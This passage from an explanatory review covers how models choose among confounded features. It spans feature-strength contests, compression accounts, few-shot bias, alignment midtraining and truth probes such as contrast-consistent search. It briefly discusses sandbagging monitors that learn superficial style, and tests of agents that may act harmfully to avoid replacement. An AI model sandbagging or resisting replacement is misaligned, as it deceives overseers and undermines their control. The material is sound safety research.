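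### Contests between 37 text features

A much larger feature-strength study from 2026 dropped the counterexamples, leaving the labels fully confounded, and tested which feature wins. It used 37 yes-or-no features of a text passage. Some are mechanical, such as whether the passage contains code or is all in capital letters. Others concern style (Spanish or English, confident or hedged), structure (a story or an explanation) or content (truth or lies, harmful or harmless advice). Nine are exact marks that a program adds, such as the random string "xq7#Kp2v".

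Thirty-seven features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build passages for 663 of them. For example, to pair language with code, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They also reversed the correlation, training on English code and Spanish prose. Using both orientations of each pair gave 1,326 contests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for both features. Both classes used the same list of topics so that a classifier couldn't infer the label from the topic. The write-up omits the number of passages each classifier trained on, so it's hard to tell how closely these contests resemble training on a handful of labels.

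The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, in three ways:

- fine-tuning all its weights to answer X or Y after reading a passage
- fitting a linear probe to its activations averaged over the whole passage
- fitting a linear probe to its activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer

The outcome of a contest is a margin, which is the classifier's log-odds in favour of one feature, averaged over the two kinds of conflict case. Margins are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 1 nat corresponds to 73% confidence and 5 nats to 99.3%.

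### One number per feature

The researchers then gave each feature $A$ a strength $S_A$ so that the margin in a contest between $A$ and $B$ is approximately

$$D_{AB} \approx S_A - S_B.$$

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one rating, and the expected result of a game depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. Least squares finds the strengths that best fit all the measured margins. With invented strengths of 12 for language, 5 for code and −3 for lying, the predicted margin is 7 nats for language over code and 15 nats for language over lying. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves the predicted margins unchanged, so the fit has 36 free parameters for 663 pairs.

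To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the rest and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% in probing.

The preferences were also almost perfectly transitive. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time in fine-tuning and 99.7% in probing. If coin flips decided each contest, at most 75% of such triples would be consistent.

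Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winning feature little or no better than chance (0.50 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). A predictor that used only the words in the passages reached about 0.67, which the researchers attribute to pairs with different vocabularies, such as Spanish and English.

These predictions cover new pairs of familiar features. Both features in a left-out pair had already been tested against most of the others, so calculating their strengths took hundreds of training runs. Predicting the result for a new feature without any such tests requires a property measurable in the pretrained model.

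### What strength tracks

For the probe on averaged activations, the winning feature can be predicted before training. The probe's feature strengths closely follow the *mean activation difference*, the distance between the average activations of passages with and without the feature. The other feature in the pair is balanced so that it cancels out. The formula $\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2$ for class averages predicts this relationship, which held even for odd features such as the random string, capital letters and *leetspeak*, which replaces letters with digits.

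Fine-tuning strengths follow this measure much less closely. The inserted marks in particular were far stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest, probably because averaging dilutes that effect. If a random string changes the activations at 5 of a passage's 200 tokens, its effect on the average is only a fortieth of its local effect, whereas a passage in Spanish differs at nearly every token. A fine-tuned model can learn to attend to the few tokens that the mark changes. The researchers offer a similar explanation but couldn't confirm it.

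The activation difference predicts fine-tuning strength better when measured at the last token of the prompt than when averaged over the passage, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63. Activations at the last token contain information from the whole passage, including any short string in it.

Exaggerating a feature also affects the two methods differently. The researchers rewrote passages to exaggerate the losing feature, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie. This moved the fine-tuning margin by 3.7 nats on average and reversed 58% of the near-ties. It moved the probe's margin by only 0.22 nats and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. Decisive contests often have margins of 5 to 20 nats, so exaggeration is unlikely to change the winner there under either method.

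A probe's result can also depend on the layer it reads. The language feature was strong in the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle layers, and was strongest in the late layers. The feature for whether a passage argues for a position showed the opposite pattern.

### Lying is a weak feature

Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI ranked among the weakest features. For probes, lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI ranked near the bottom at every layer.

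In one contest, the labels fitted both lying and emotional tone. One test passage claimed, in a flat tone, that ocean tides come from underground engines installed in 1812 by "Emperor Neptune VII". Every sentence was false, but the classifier put the passage in the "not emotional" class with a margin of 5.6 nats, or 99.6% confidence.

This matters to anyone who trains a classifier to monitor an AI system. The write-up gives the example of *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. If developers have no natural examples of sandbagging and generate some artificially, a classifier may learn to recognise the artificial text instead. The rankings suggest that it would learn almost any consistent difference in style rather than the property the developers care about.

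The researchers repeated the contests for the safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, all these features became stronger, harmfulness by a lot and the others by less. They remained mostly weak relative to the other features, though harmfulness became more competitive. The probe changed less. (Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped fine-tuning more than probing.)

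### Other models and other kinds of training

The rankings carried over to other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the researchers compared the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B with those from four larger models. In fine-tuning, the rank correlation was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. For two models from other developers, it was 0.86 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.87 (OLMo-2-7B).

For probes, all four correlations were 0.98 or 0.99, which is surprising for models from three developers with different training data. This suggests that which features dominate averaged activations depends more on the text than on the model. The fine-tuning correlations are also high, but with a correlation of 0.82, the winning feature could still differ between models in many close cases.

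Probing and fine-tuning the same model agreed less, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation had been 0.87 on an earlier list of 21 features. The later list added more inserted marks and safety-related features, which are where the two methods disagree most.

The researchers also used the earlier list to test other kinds of training. In one test, they trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for instance to write cheerfully after one and gloomily after the other. On conflict cases, the behaviour followed the feature that had won the classification contest in every well-separated pair they tested. The score was about +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1, which means the behaviour followed the winning feature roughly 90% of the time. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, scored almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning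 (0.80 and 0.81).

The same thing happened when the trained behaviour was refusing requests (+0.83), showing caution (+0.60) or disclosing information (+0.56). A reward model, which learns from human or AI preferences how to score answers, also followed the stronger feature when quality and style were correlated in its training data. These results agree with those of Cruz and colleagues, but the tests covered only pairs with a clear favourite.

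### Where the predictions fail

In fine-tuning, the feature a model learns sometimes depends on the direction of the correlation between the two features, so a single strength per feature can't always predict the winner. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the correlation also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging, and between sycophancy and the use of parentheses.

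These reversals happened almost only in fine-tuning, which is consistent with the formula for probes. For a probe, reversing the correlation only swaps $u + v$ and $u - v$ in the product $(u + v) \cdot (u - v)$, so the same feature wins. The formula doesn't cover fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the features. Reversals were more common when the two features were correlated in the activations, but many correlated pairs showed none, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which pairs would.

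Closely matched features are a bigger problem for prediction. According to the write-up, about 40% of fine-tuning runs on such features produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input and used neither feature. This points to failed training, because a model that had learned "only passages with both features" would give a constant answer on the conflict cases but not on nearly every input. In the other runs, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won.

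The two-feature rankings also don't extend simply to cases with more features. When the researchers correlated six features with six classes, probing and fine-tuning results agreed less, by an amount that depended on which layer they probed. Real training sets can contain dozens of features that fit the labels, so this limit matters more in practice than the occasional reversal.

### How much confidence the study deserves

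According to the study, its author designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work and often misunderstood instructions. The author checked the designs and baselines, ran an automated reviewer and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but didn't review the code in detail.

The author is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The author worries most about the generated passages, having only spot-checked them. If the language model wrote lies in a slightly different style from truths, for example, the measured strength of lying would include the strength of that style.

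The broad pattern that the easier feature tends to win is better supported than any single ranking. Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern with different models, features and measures of salience, and the probe results follow from simple geometry. The claim about safety-related features depends more on this one set of passages.

### Predicting from the training data alone

Measuring extractability or feature strength requires naming the competing features in advance and having examples that separate them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the effect of a training set without such examples in *From Data to Behavior*. Their training sets looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences, for example towards pandas or Ronald Reagan, although neither people nor language models could find any mention of pandas or Reagan in the data. They didn't study competition between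 two labelled features.

The method runs the untrained model on the training examples and averages the last-token activations across them. It then adds a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers a test question such as "What is your favorite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
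| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was right about the direction in three of four cases and roughly right about the size in two. It was badly wrong for New York City. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the New York City figure even further, to 0.8%. The drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general, an effect that an average of the training activations doesn't capture.

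Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple by trying a range of values and reporting the best result. The right multiple varies with the model and the task, and in the Reagan case a multiple of 3 already made the model produce nonsense. Anyone forecasting before training would have to choose the multiple without knowing the outcome.

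## How do the number of labels and the amount of pretraining change the outcome?

The strengths of two features can predict which one a model learns from a given training set, but this may change as the set grows. A simple rule that is nearly always right may be the best choice when there are few labels. With thousands of labels, its mistakes add up, and a more complicated rule that makes no mistakes can become better. Pretraining can change how many labels it takes for this to happen, because it changes how much the model still has to learn about each rule.

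### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this trade-off as a formula. They treat learning as the problem of describing all the labels in as few bits as possible. A description has two parts: the rule itself, and whatever information about the labels the rule leaves out. For $N$ labels, the learner chooses the rule $p$ that minimises

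$$L(p) + N \cdot d(p).$$

The *model cost* $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The *excess data cost* $d(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule uses compared with the best possible predictions.

Suppose a spurious rule requires 100 bits plus 0.2 extra bits per label, while the intended rule requires 400 bits and no extra bits per label. The total bits are then as follows.

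| Labels | Spurious rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 bits | 400 bits |
| 1,500 | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,100 bits | 400 bits |

The switch comes where the totals are equal, which is at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{d_{\text{spurious}}} = \frac{400 - 100}{0.2} = 1{,}500.$$

If pretraining shortens the description of the intended rule to 150 bits, the switch to that rule happens at 250 labels instead. If the labels are fully confounded, the spurious rule needs no extra bits to encode them, so its total stays at 100 bits however many labels there are. Adding labels then never causes a switch, and only a change in the rules' description lengths can.

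The waste depends on how often the spurious feature disagrees with the label. If the intended concept determines the label, and the spurious feature matches it on a share $p$ of each class, the spurious rule wastes

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per label. A waste of 0.2 bits corresponds to a match of about 97%. With the same model costs, the switch would come at about 1,050 labels for a 95% match and 3,700 for a 99% match. The number of counterexamples at the switch varies much less: about 52 in the first case and 37 in the second.

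With very few labels, memorising them takes fewer bits than stating either rule in the example. Listing 20 yes-or-no labels takes 20 bits, while the spurious rule alone takes 100. Marty and colleagues therefore regard memorisation as the rational solution when there is too little data to justify any rule. A model can learn a rule from a handful of labels only if the rule already takes very few bits to describe, for instance because it picks out one feature that the representation already encodes. Picking one of 1,000 equally prominent features takes about 10 bits, and picking a more salient one would take fewer. The 10-bit figure agrees with the earlier estimate that ten labels are enough to rule out most accidental matches among 1,000 features.

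### A test with coloured digits

Nobody can compute the shortest description of what a neural network has learned, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from learning curves, much as Lovering and colleagues did for extractability. They train networks on data in which only one feature predicts the label, using larger and larger training sets. The model cost is the total amount by which the earlier networks predict new labels worse than the final one:

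$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (b_i - b_i^{*}),$$

where $b_i$ is the number of bits that label $i$ costs under a network trained only on the labels before it, and $b_i^{*}$ is the number it costs under the final network. A rule that a network learns from few examples is therefore cheap.

The predictions were tested on small networks trained from random initialisation to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the first test, the digit's shape always determined the label, while its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks with small training sets relied on colour, and those with larger ones relied on shape. The switch happened at about the predicted training-set size, but it was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one.

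In the second test, more data made the networks stop using the robust rule. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that read every digit correctly would still match only 85% of them. Each image also used one of two colour codes. Red meant the label "high" in one code and "low" in the other, and both codes were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. But a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which code applied. Each code had 50 patterns, and a network that memorised all 100 could work out every label from the colour, including the flipped ones.

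More labels favour the rule that predicts them best, which isn't always the intended one. Networks with medium-sized training sets relied on shape, because memorising the patterns requires a much more complex model. With more data, they switched to the patterns and colours, which would fail on images from a source with new patterns or codes. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks may be another case of this.

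Marty and colleagues repeated the tests with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports the theory in a simple setting, but the predictions required training many networks on data in which the competing features were already separated. The theory also compares rules that use entirely different features, whereas real networks often combine several.

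Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe the robust rule, because the model has already learned some of the structure it needs from unlabelled data. They did not test this, and all their networks started from random weights. Pretraining could also shorten the description of the spurious rule. If, in the example, the spurious rule fell from 100 bits to 10 and the robust rule from 400 to 310, the switch to the robust rule would still come at 1,500 labels. For the switch to come earlier, pretraining would have to save more bits on the robust rule than on the spurious one.

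### Results with one and five labels per class

Most of the image experiments so far used thousands of labels. In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) tested *few-shot* classifiers, which first train on many labelled images of some classes and then learn new classes from a few examples each. Each task had five new classes with either one or five labelled images per class, for a total of 5 or 25 labels.

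They built the tasks from existing image collections in three steps.

1. An image-captioning model describes every test image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes, such as "water" or "green".
2. For each class, the program picks an attribute at random and selects labelled examples that have it and lack the attributes chosen for the other classes. All the labelled lions might be near water, for instance.
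3. The test images of that class lack its attribute and, where possible, have an attribute that went with another class.

The chosen attributes and the classes are thus fully confounded in the labelled images, and most test images are conflict cases. Each classifier's score is its accuracy on the worst of the five classes, averaged over 3,000 tasks. The table compares the scores of *prototypical networks* on these tasks with their scores on randomly drawn ones. These networks average the representations of each class's examples and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average.

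| Image collection | Labels per class | Random tasks | Confounded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 52.0% | 32.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 62.5% | 31.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 5 | 75.7% | 60.1% |

Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods and found that the gap between random and confounded tasks generally grew with more labels. On miniImageNet, the average gap was about 7 percentage points with one label per class and 15 with five.

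In the table, extra labels helped even on the confounded tasks, but by fewer points than on the random tasks. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers relied more on the spurious attributes. Accuracy on the random tasks also roughly doubled, so scores on the confounded tasks were about a third lower in both cases. The scores with one label were also close to the minimum, since random guessing would give about 9% on this worst-class measure. And because the program tends to select test images with few other common attributes, some of the gap may come from unusual pictures.

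*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026), a newer benchmark for sound, gives clearer evidence. It mixes recordings of events such as coughing with quieter backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner. The test clips contain the same kinds of event as the labelled clips, paired with either the same backgrounds or different ones. The accuracies below are for prototypical networks.

| Audio network | Labels per class | Same backgrounds | Changed backgrounds |
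|---|---|---|---|
| Small, four layers | 1 | 52.1% | 49.8% |
| Small, four layers | 5 | 71.9% | 61.2% |
| CLAP, pretrained | 5 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, pretrained | 5 | 94.7% | 85.0% |

Changing the backgrounds lowered the small network's accuracy by 2.3 points with one label and 10.8 points with five. The drop also grew as a share of accuracy, from about 4% to 15%. Most of the other methods showed the same pattern.

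Averaging helps to explain it. Suppose the background shifts a class's representations by $u$, the event itself shifts them by $v$, and each recording adds its own random variation $\varepsilon$. If all the examples share a background, the average of $K$ examples is roughly

$$u + v + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Going from one example to five cuts the random variation by more than half, but both $u$ and $v$ remain. The classifier gets better at recognising both the event and the background. Accuracy with changed backgrounds still rose from 49.8% to 61.2%, so the extra labels helped on balance.

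Pretraining on much more audio raised accuracy but didn't remove the problem. With CLAP, changing the backgrounds nearly tripled the error rate, from 4.7% to 13.0%. The method used to turn representations into labels mattered more. Proto-LP, which links similar clips in the unlabelled test set and spreads the labels along these links, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points of accuracy on the four large pretrained models when the backgrounds changed. But it needs a batch of test clips, and its accuracy was far lower on the small networks, whose representations don't group the clips as neatly.

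### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

If pretraining makes the intended concept easier to learn, a model with more pretraining should choose that concept more often when the labels are ambiguous. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pretraining twelve copies of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

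Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20 ambiguous tasks with 10,000 sentences each. Every task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the sentences labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the others had neither. They then tested the models on conflict cases, where the two features point to different labels, and scored each model from −1 (always follows the surface feature) to +1 (always follows the linguistic one).

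Warstadt and colleagues first checked whether the models could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. Most models did so almost perfectly, even with little pretraining, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the linguistic features poorly. The researchers left such cases out of the comparison.

On the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface features. Only the public RoBERTa often followed the linguistic ones, and it still followed the surface features much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to rely on them over surface features.

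Adding counterexamples revealed smaller differences between the models. The table shows how many of the 10,000 training sentences had to be counterexamples before a model began to favor the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | 0 to 10, depending on the task |

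The compression account predicts this pattern if pretraining shortens the description of the linguistic rule relative to that of the surface rule. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a single model that was also trained on other kinds of text, including news and web pages.

The averages don't show how much the results varied between surface features. Most models chose the linguistic rule over sentence length without any counterexamples, but they strongly preferred a feature based on capital letters to the linguistic rule. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", only the public RoBERTa usually chose the linguistic rule without counterexamples.

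Later results on the same test come mainly from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports mostly negative scores, meaning that these models also preferred surface features. Models trained on the larger of two text collections usually scored higher than those trained on the smaller.

It also found that some models with a different architecture or a planned order of training texts did much better on certain tasks. One of them, ELC-BERT, sometimes outscored Llama 2, which had far more pretraining. The advantage may be narrow, since *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives ELC-BERT overall scores of only −0.01 and 0.10. The paper concludes that models can hardly acquire a linguistic preference from fewer than 100 million words. Later rounds of the competition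 dropped the test.

For image models, the content of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch classified mainly by colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet classified mainly by species. ImageNet contains many labelled pictures of dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned the intended distinction. The experiment directly shows that pretraining can change which of two competing features a network uses, although it didn't test training on few labels.

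### When pretraining favours the spurious feature

Pretraining can also make a spurious feature easier to use. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one network to classify people in CelebA photographs as men or women, and three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images to detect each of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the network detected the attribute in images that lacked it.

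The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the most biased comparison network for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), but not for the other seven. Wang and Russakovsky looked at three things that might explain why the attributes differed.

- **Correlation:** the inherited bias was larger when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data (effect size 2.19, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 3.85).
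- **Salience:** it was also larger when gender was more salient than the attribute (1.30, from 0.27 to 2.34). To measure salience, they made gender and the attribute perfectly correlated and checked which one a network learned better.
- **Number of images:** more fine-tuning data reduced the inherited bias. For earrings, it no longer mattered which pretrained network they used after about 512 images. For eye bags, which are less salient and more correlated with gender, this took about 4,096.

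The first two estimates are imprecise because they come from 11 attributes, each at two levels of correlation. The third result has an exception in a heavily skewed set of everyday photographs, where increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 10,000 images made the inherited bias larger. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the correlation was so strong that the network still benefited from learning it. This fits the compression account, in which more labeled examples help only to the extent that the spurious rule misclassifies them.

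Changing the mix of labels could do more than adding labels of the same kind. In one experiment with 1,024 images, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. Raising this share to 30% cut the difference in false positives from 0.46 to 0.27 and left accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, at 0.88. At 40%, the difference fell to 0.05 and accuracy to 0.85. With 128 images, reducing the bias took a larger change in the mix.

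Networks trained from scratch were less biased than the pretrained ones until the training set became large, but they were much less accurate. Training from scratch is therefore rarely a practical way to avoid the biases of pretraining when labels are few.

### Raising a concept's salience without labels

Pretraining changes which features a model tends to use, so brief extra training on relevant text might make the intended concept more salient without new labels. Burns and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, while studying how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels. The task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred.

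Before using any labels, the researchers trained the strong model to predict the text of all the answers, good and bad, without indicating which ones people had preferred. They then trained it on the weaker model's labels. To measure success, they took the gap in performance between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, and calculated the share of it that the method closes, called the *performance gap recovered*. Training on the answer text first improved this by about 10–20%, even though the strong model used for comparison got the same extra training.

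They interpret this as an effect of salience, but they didn't measure salience directly in this experiment. They also note that people or stronger models wrote some of the answers, so the text may have contained clues about what a good answer looks like.

Burns and colleagues also used linear probes to measure how well a strong model encoded the intended concept. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weaker model's labels, such probes averaged 78%. Fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weaker model's flawed labels had therefore made the intended concept easier to decode, as training on confounded labels did for hair colour in CelebA.

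In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the problem of ambiguous labels. They fine-tuned language models on conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences were consistent with a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese.

Before this fine-tuning, one copy of Llama 3.1-8B was trained on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The result held across four random seeds. Models trained only on the documents showed these values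 less strongly, so the ambiguous conversations also contributed.

The documents needed no labels for individual examples, but they explicitly stated the intended reason. They therefore worked partly as a description of the task, not just as extra text on the same subject.

Li and colleagues also tested whether first training a model on documents about the intended behaviour reduces the number of examples that fine-tuning needs. They fine-tuned models on 1,250 to 80,000 examples of good behaviour in simple conversations, then tested them as office agents that discover they may be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. Training on the documents first gave results similar to fine-tuning alone on 10 to 60 times as many examples. For one model, however, this advantage disappeared with the largest training sets when the examples included written reasoning.

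OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 extra documents about AI systems that behaved well. They trained a second copy on documents about systems that behaved badly, and a third got no extra documents. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks.

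The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories in them. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the general topic of good and bad AI behaviour more salient, whichever kind of behaviour they described.

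After training their models on the documents, Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour that the documents explained, whereas OpenAI followed the documents with training on unrelated tasks. Documents may be better at shaping how a model interprets ambiguous examples than at changing behaviour that later training never demonstrates.

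## What happens when the intended concept is truth?

Someone who labels claims as true or false has to rely on what they know or can look up, whereas someone who labels bird photographs can check by looking at the picture again. The labels for claims therefore always fit a second concept, what the labeller believes. Language models learn a great deal about both truth and human beliefs from pretraining, because predicting human text requires information about facts and common mistakes.

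When the intended concept is truth, the spurious feature is the labeller's belief. An example that separates the two would be a false claim that the labeller believes, labelled "false". The labeller can't supply one, because anyone who knew to write "false" would no longer believe the claim. Experts can correct other people's mistakes, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, contains many examples of this kind. These examples eliminate the rule "what most people believe", but "what a well-read expert believes" still fits the labels.

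Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose a labeller is right about 95% of claims, true and false alike, and the errors come from misconceptions that the model knows about. The belief rule then fits every label, while the truth rule wastes about 0.29 bits per label by the compression formula. More labels from this person strengthen the case for the wrong rule. (Careless slips don't have this effect, because no rule predicts them.)

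On some tasks, people already label much less accurately than a model can. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The five people were right about 60% of the time, while a language model trained on correct labels was right about 80% of the time.

The research group ARC calls the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). *Two challenges for ELK* describes it as designing one AI system, the reporter, to answer questions about how another understands the world. The main worry is that the reporter will learn to answer from something other than what the other system believes.

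### From easy claims to hard ones

One approach, *easy-to-hard generalisation*, is to train only on claims people can label reliably and hope the classifier also works on claims they can't. This avoids most labelling mistakes, but it removes most of the conflict cases, because people are usually right about easy claims. Easy claims may also share features that harder ones lack.

Negation is a simple example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes on simple facts stated without the word "not". From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new claims of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they got negated claims almost exactly backwards. Their AUROC, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one, was close to 0, while guessing would give 0.5. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same claims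 handled negation well.

A model of activations from Bürger and colleagues (2024) helps to explain this. Let $\tau$ be +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and let $p$ be +1 for affirmative claims and −1 for negated ones. Each claim shifts the average activation of its topic by

$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. On affirmative claims $p = 1$, so the two directions are fully confounded. By the earlier formula for class averages, a probe trained on these claims gives a true negated claim a score proportional to $\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$. It therefore handles negation correctly only in layers where the general truth direction is the longer of the two.

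Including negated statements in the training data removes this ambiguity. *Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger and colleagues' method to fit a truth direction in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The training data were four sets of 354 labelled statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, including negated ones. On 200 new statements, the direction reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. But with the threshold set to accept 1% of false statements, it accepted only half of the true ones in the median model.

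But people can check all of these training statements, so the labels still fit "what an informed person believes". In the same study, each model had learned from texts about one of several mutually incompatible worlds. In all 12 cases that allowed the test, negating a claim lowered its truth score if the claim came from the model's own world and raised it if the claim came from another. The direction therefore seems to track what a model treats as true, which can be false.

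Evidence on transfer between more varied tasks is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) lists earlier studies in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data, but it found only limited transfer in either direction in its own experiments. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which would explain why probes trained on one task often fail on another.

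Even when training on an easier task transfers to a hard one, the transfer is difficult to confirm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that validating the easier task requires better ways to evaluate the hard one. But people turned to the easier task because they couldn't evaluate the hard one.

### Searching for consistency instead of using labels

Another approach, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which looks for a direction in the activations that is consistent with the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

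1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the statement is true, by minimising

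$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big).$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

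Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, using at most 600 unlabelled questions from each. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on correct labels. CCS often worked with very few contrast pairs. Using the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) of the differences within pairs was almost as accurate, at 70.1%. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature once the "Yes" and "No" averages are removed.

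Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may just have made the prompts unusual, rather than causing the model to give false answers while its activations encoded the truth.

### Why consistency isn't enough

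Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with $h = 1$ for yes and $h = 0$ for no. Let the probe output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss for each question is then

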